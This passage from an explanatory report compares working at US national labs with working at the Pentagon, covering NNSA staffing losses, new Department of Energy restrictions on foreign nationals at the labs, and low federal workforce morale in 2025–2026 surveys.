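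The NNSA also has fewer people to enforce the rules that remain. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reported in October that the agency lost 236 of its 1,991 federal employees between early fiscal 2025 and the second quarter of fiscal 2026. With about 70,000 contractor staff, the agency went from roughly 35 contractors per federal employee to 40. Scientists may spend less time on paperwork as a result, but fewer officials would check how well a lab guarded frontier models.

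Foreign staff at the labs face new restrictions. The Department of Energy's March 2026 order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, bars citizens of countries on the department's sensitive list from directly supervising cleared contractor employees without a waiver. At Berkeley Lab, new employees from those countries can't start until the department has reviewed them, and the lab advises allowing 60 days for this. The reviews recur every two years, and employees who fail one lose their jobs. Staff from the highest-risk countries can no longer host visitors from any country on the list.

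These rules affect many people, because the labs formally employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, according to figures from Senator Tom Cotton in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The NSA and the CIA hire only US citizens. Openness to foreign scientists was one of the clearest differences between the labs and intelligence agencies, and that difference is narrowing.

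Morale is low at the Pentagon, but nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of lab staff. The government canceled its 2025 survey of federal workers, so the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service ran a substitute. The Partnership's president called morale "as low as imaginable," according to E&E News' *Survey finds feds’ ‘morale is as low as imaginable’*. Defense One's *Defense workers' morale has plunged under Trump, survey finds* (2026) reported that only 9 percent of the Army's civilian employees found Hegseth's leadership motivating. The Pentagon's civilian workforce fell from about 795,000 to 694,000 in roughly a year, according to Navy Times' *DOD civilian satisfaction scores drop sharply in independent 2025 survey* (2026), and the people who left were probably unhappier than those who stayed.

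The survey covered federal employees, so it left out almost everyone at the labs. Because lab scientists work for contractors, they were protected from the government-wide resignation offers that emptied many Pentagon offices, but not from the budget cuts. Someone choosing between a lab and the Pentagon would have to ask staff in a particular group how many colleagues have left and whether its funding is secure for the next year.
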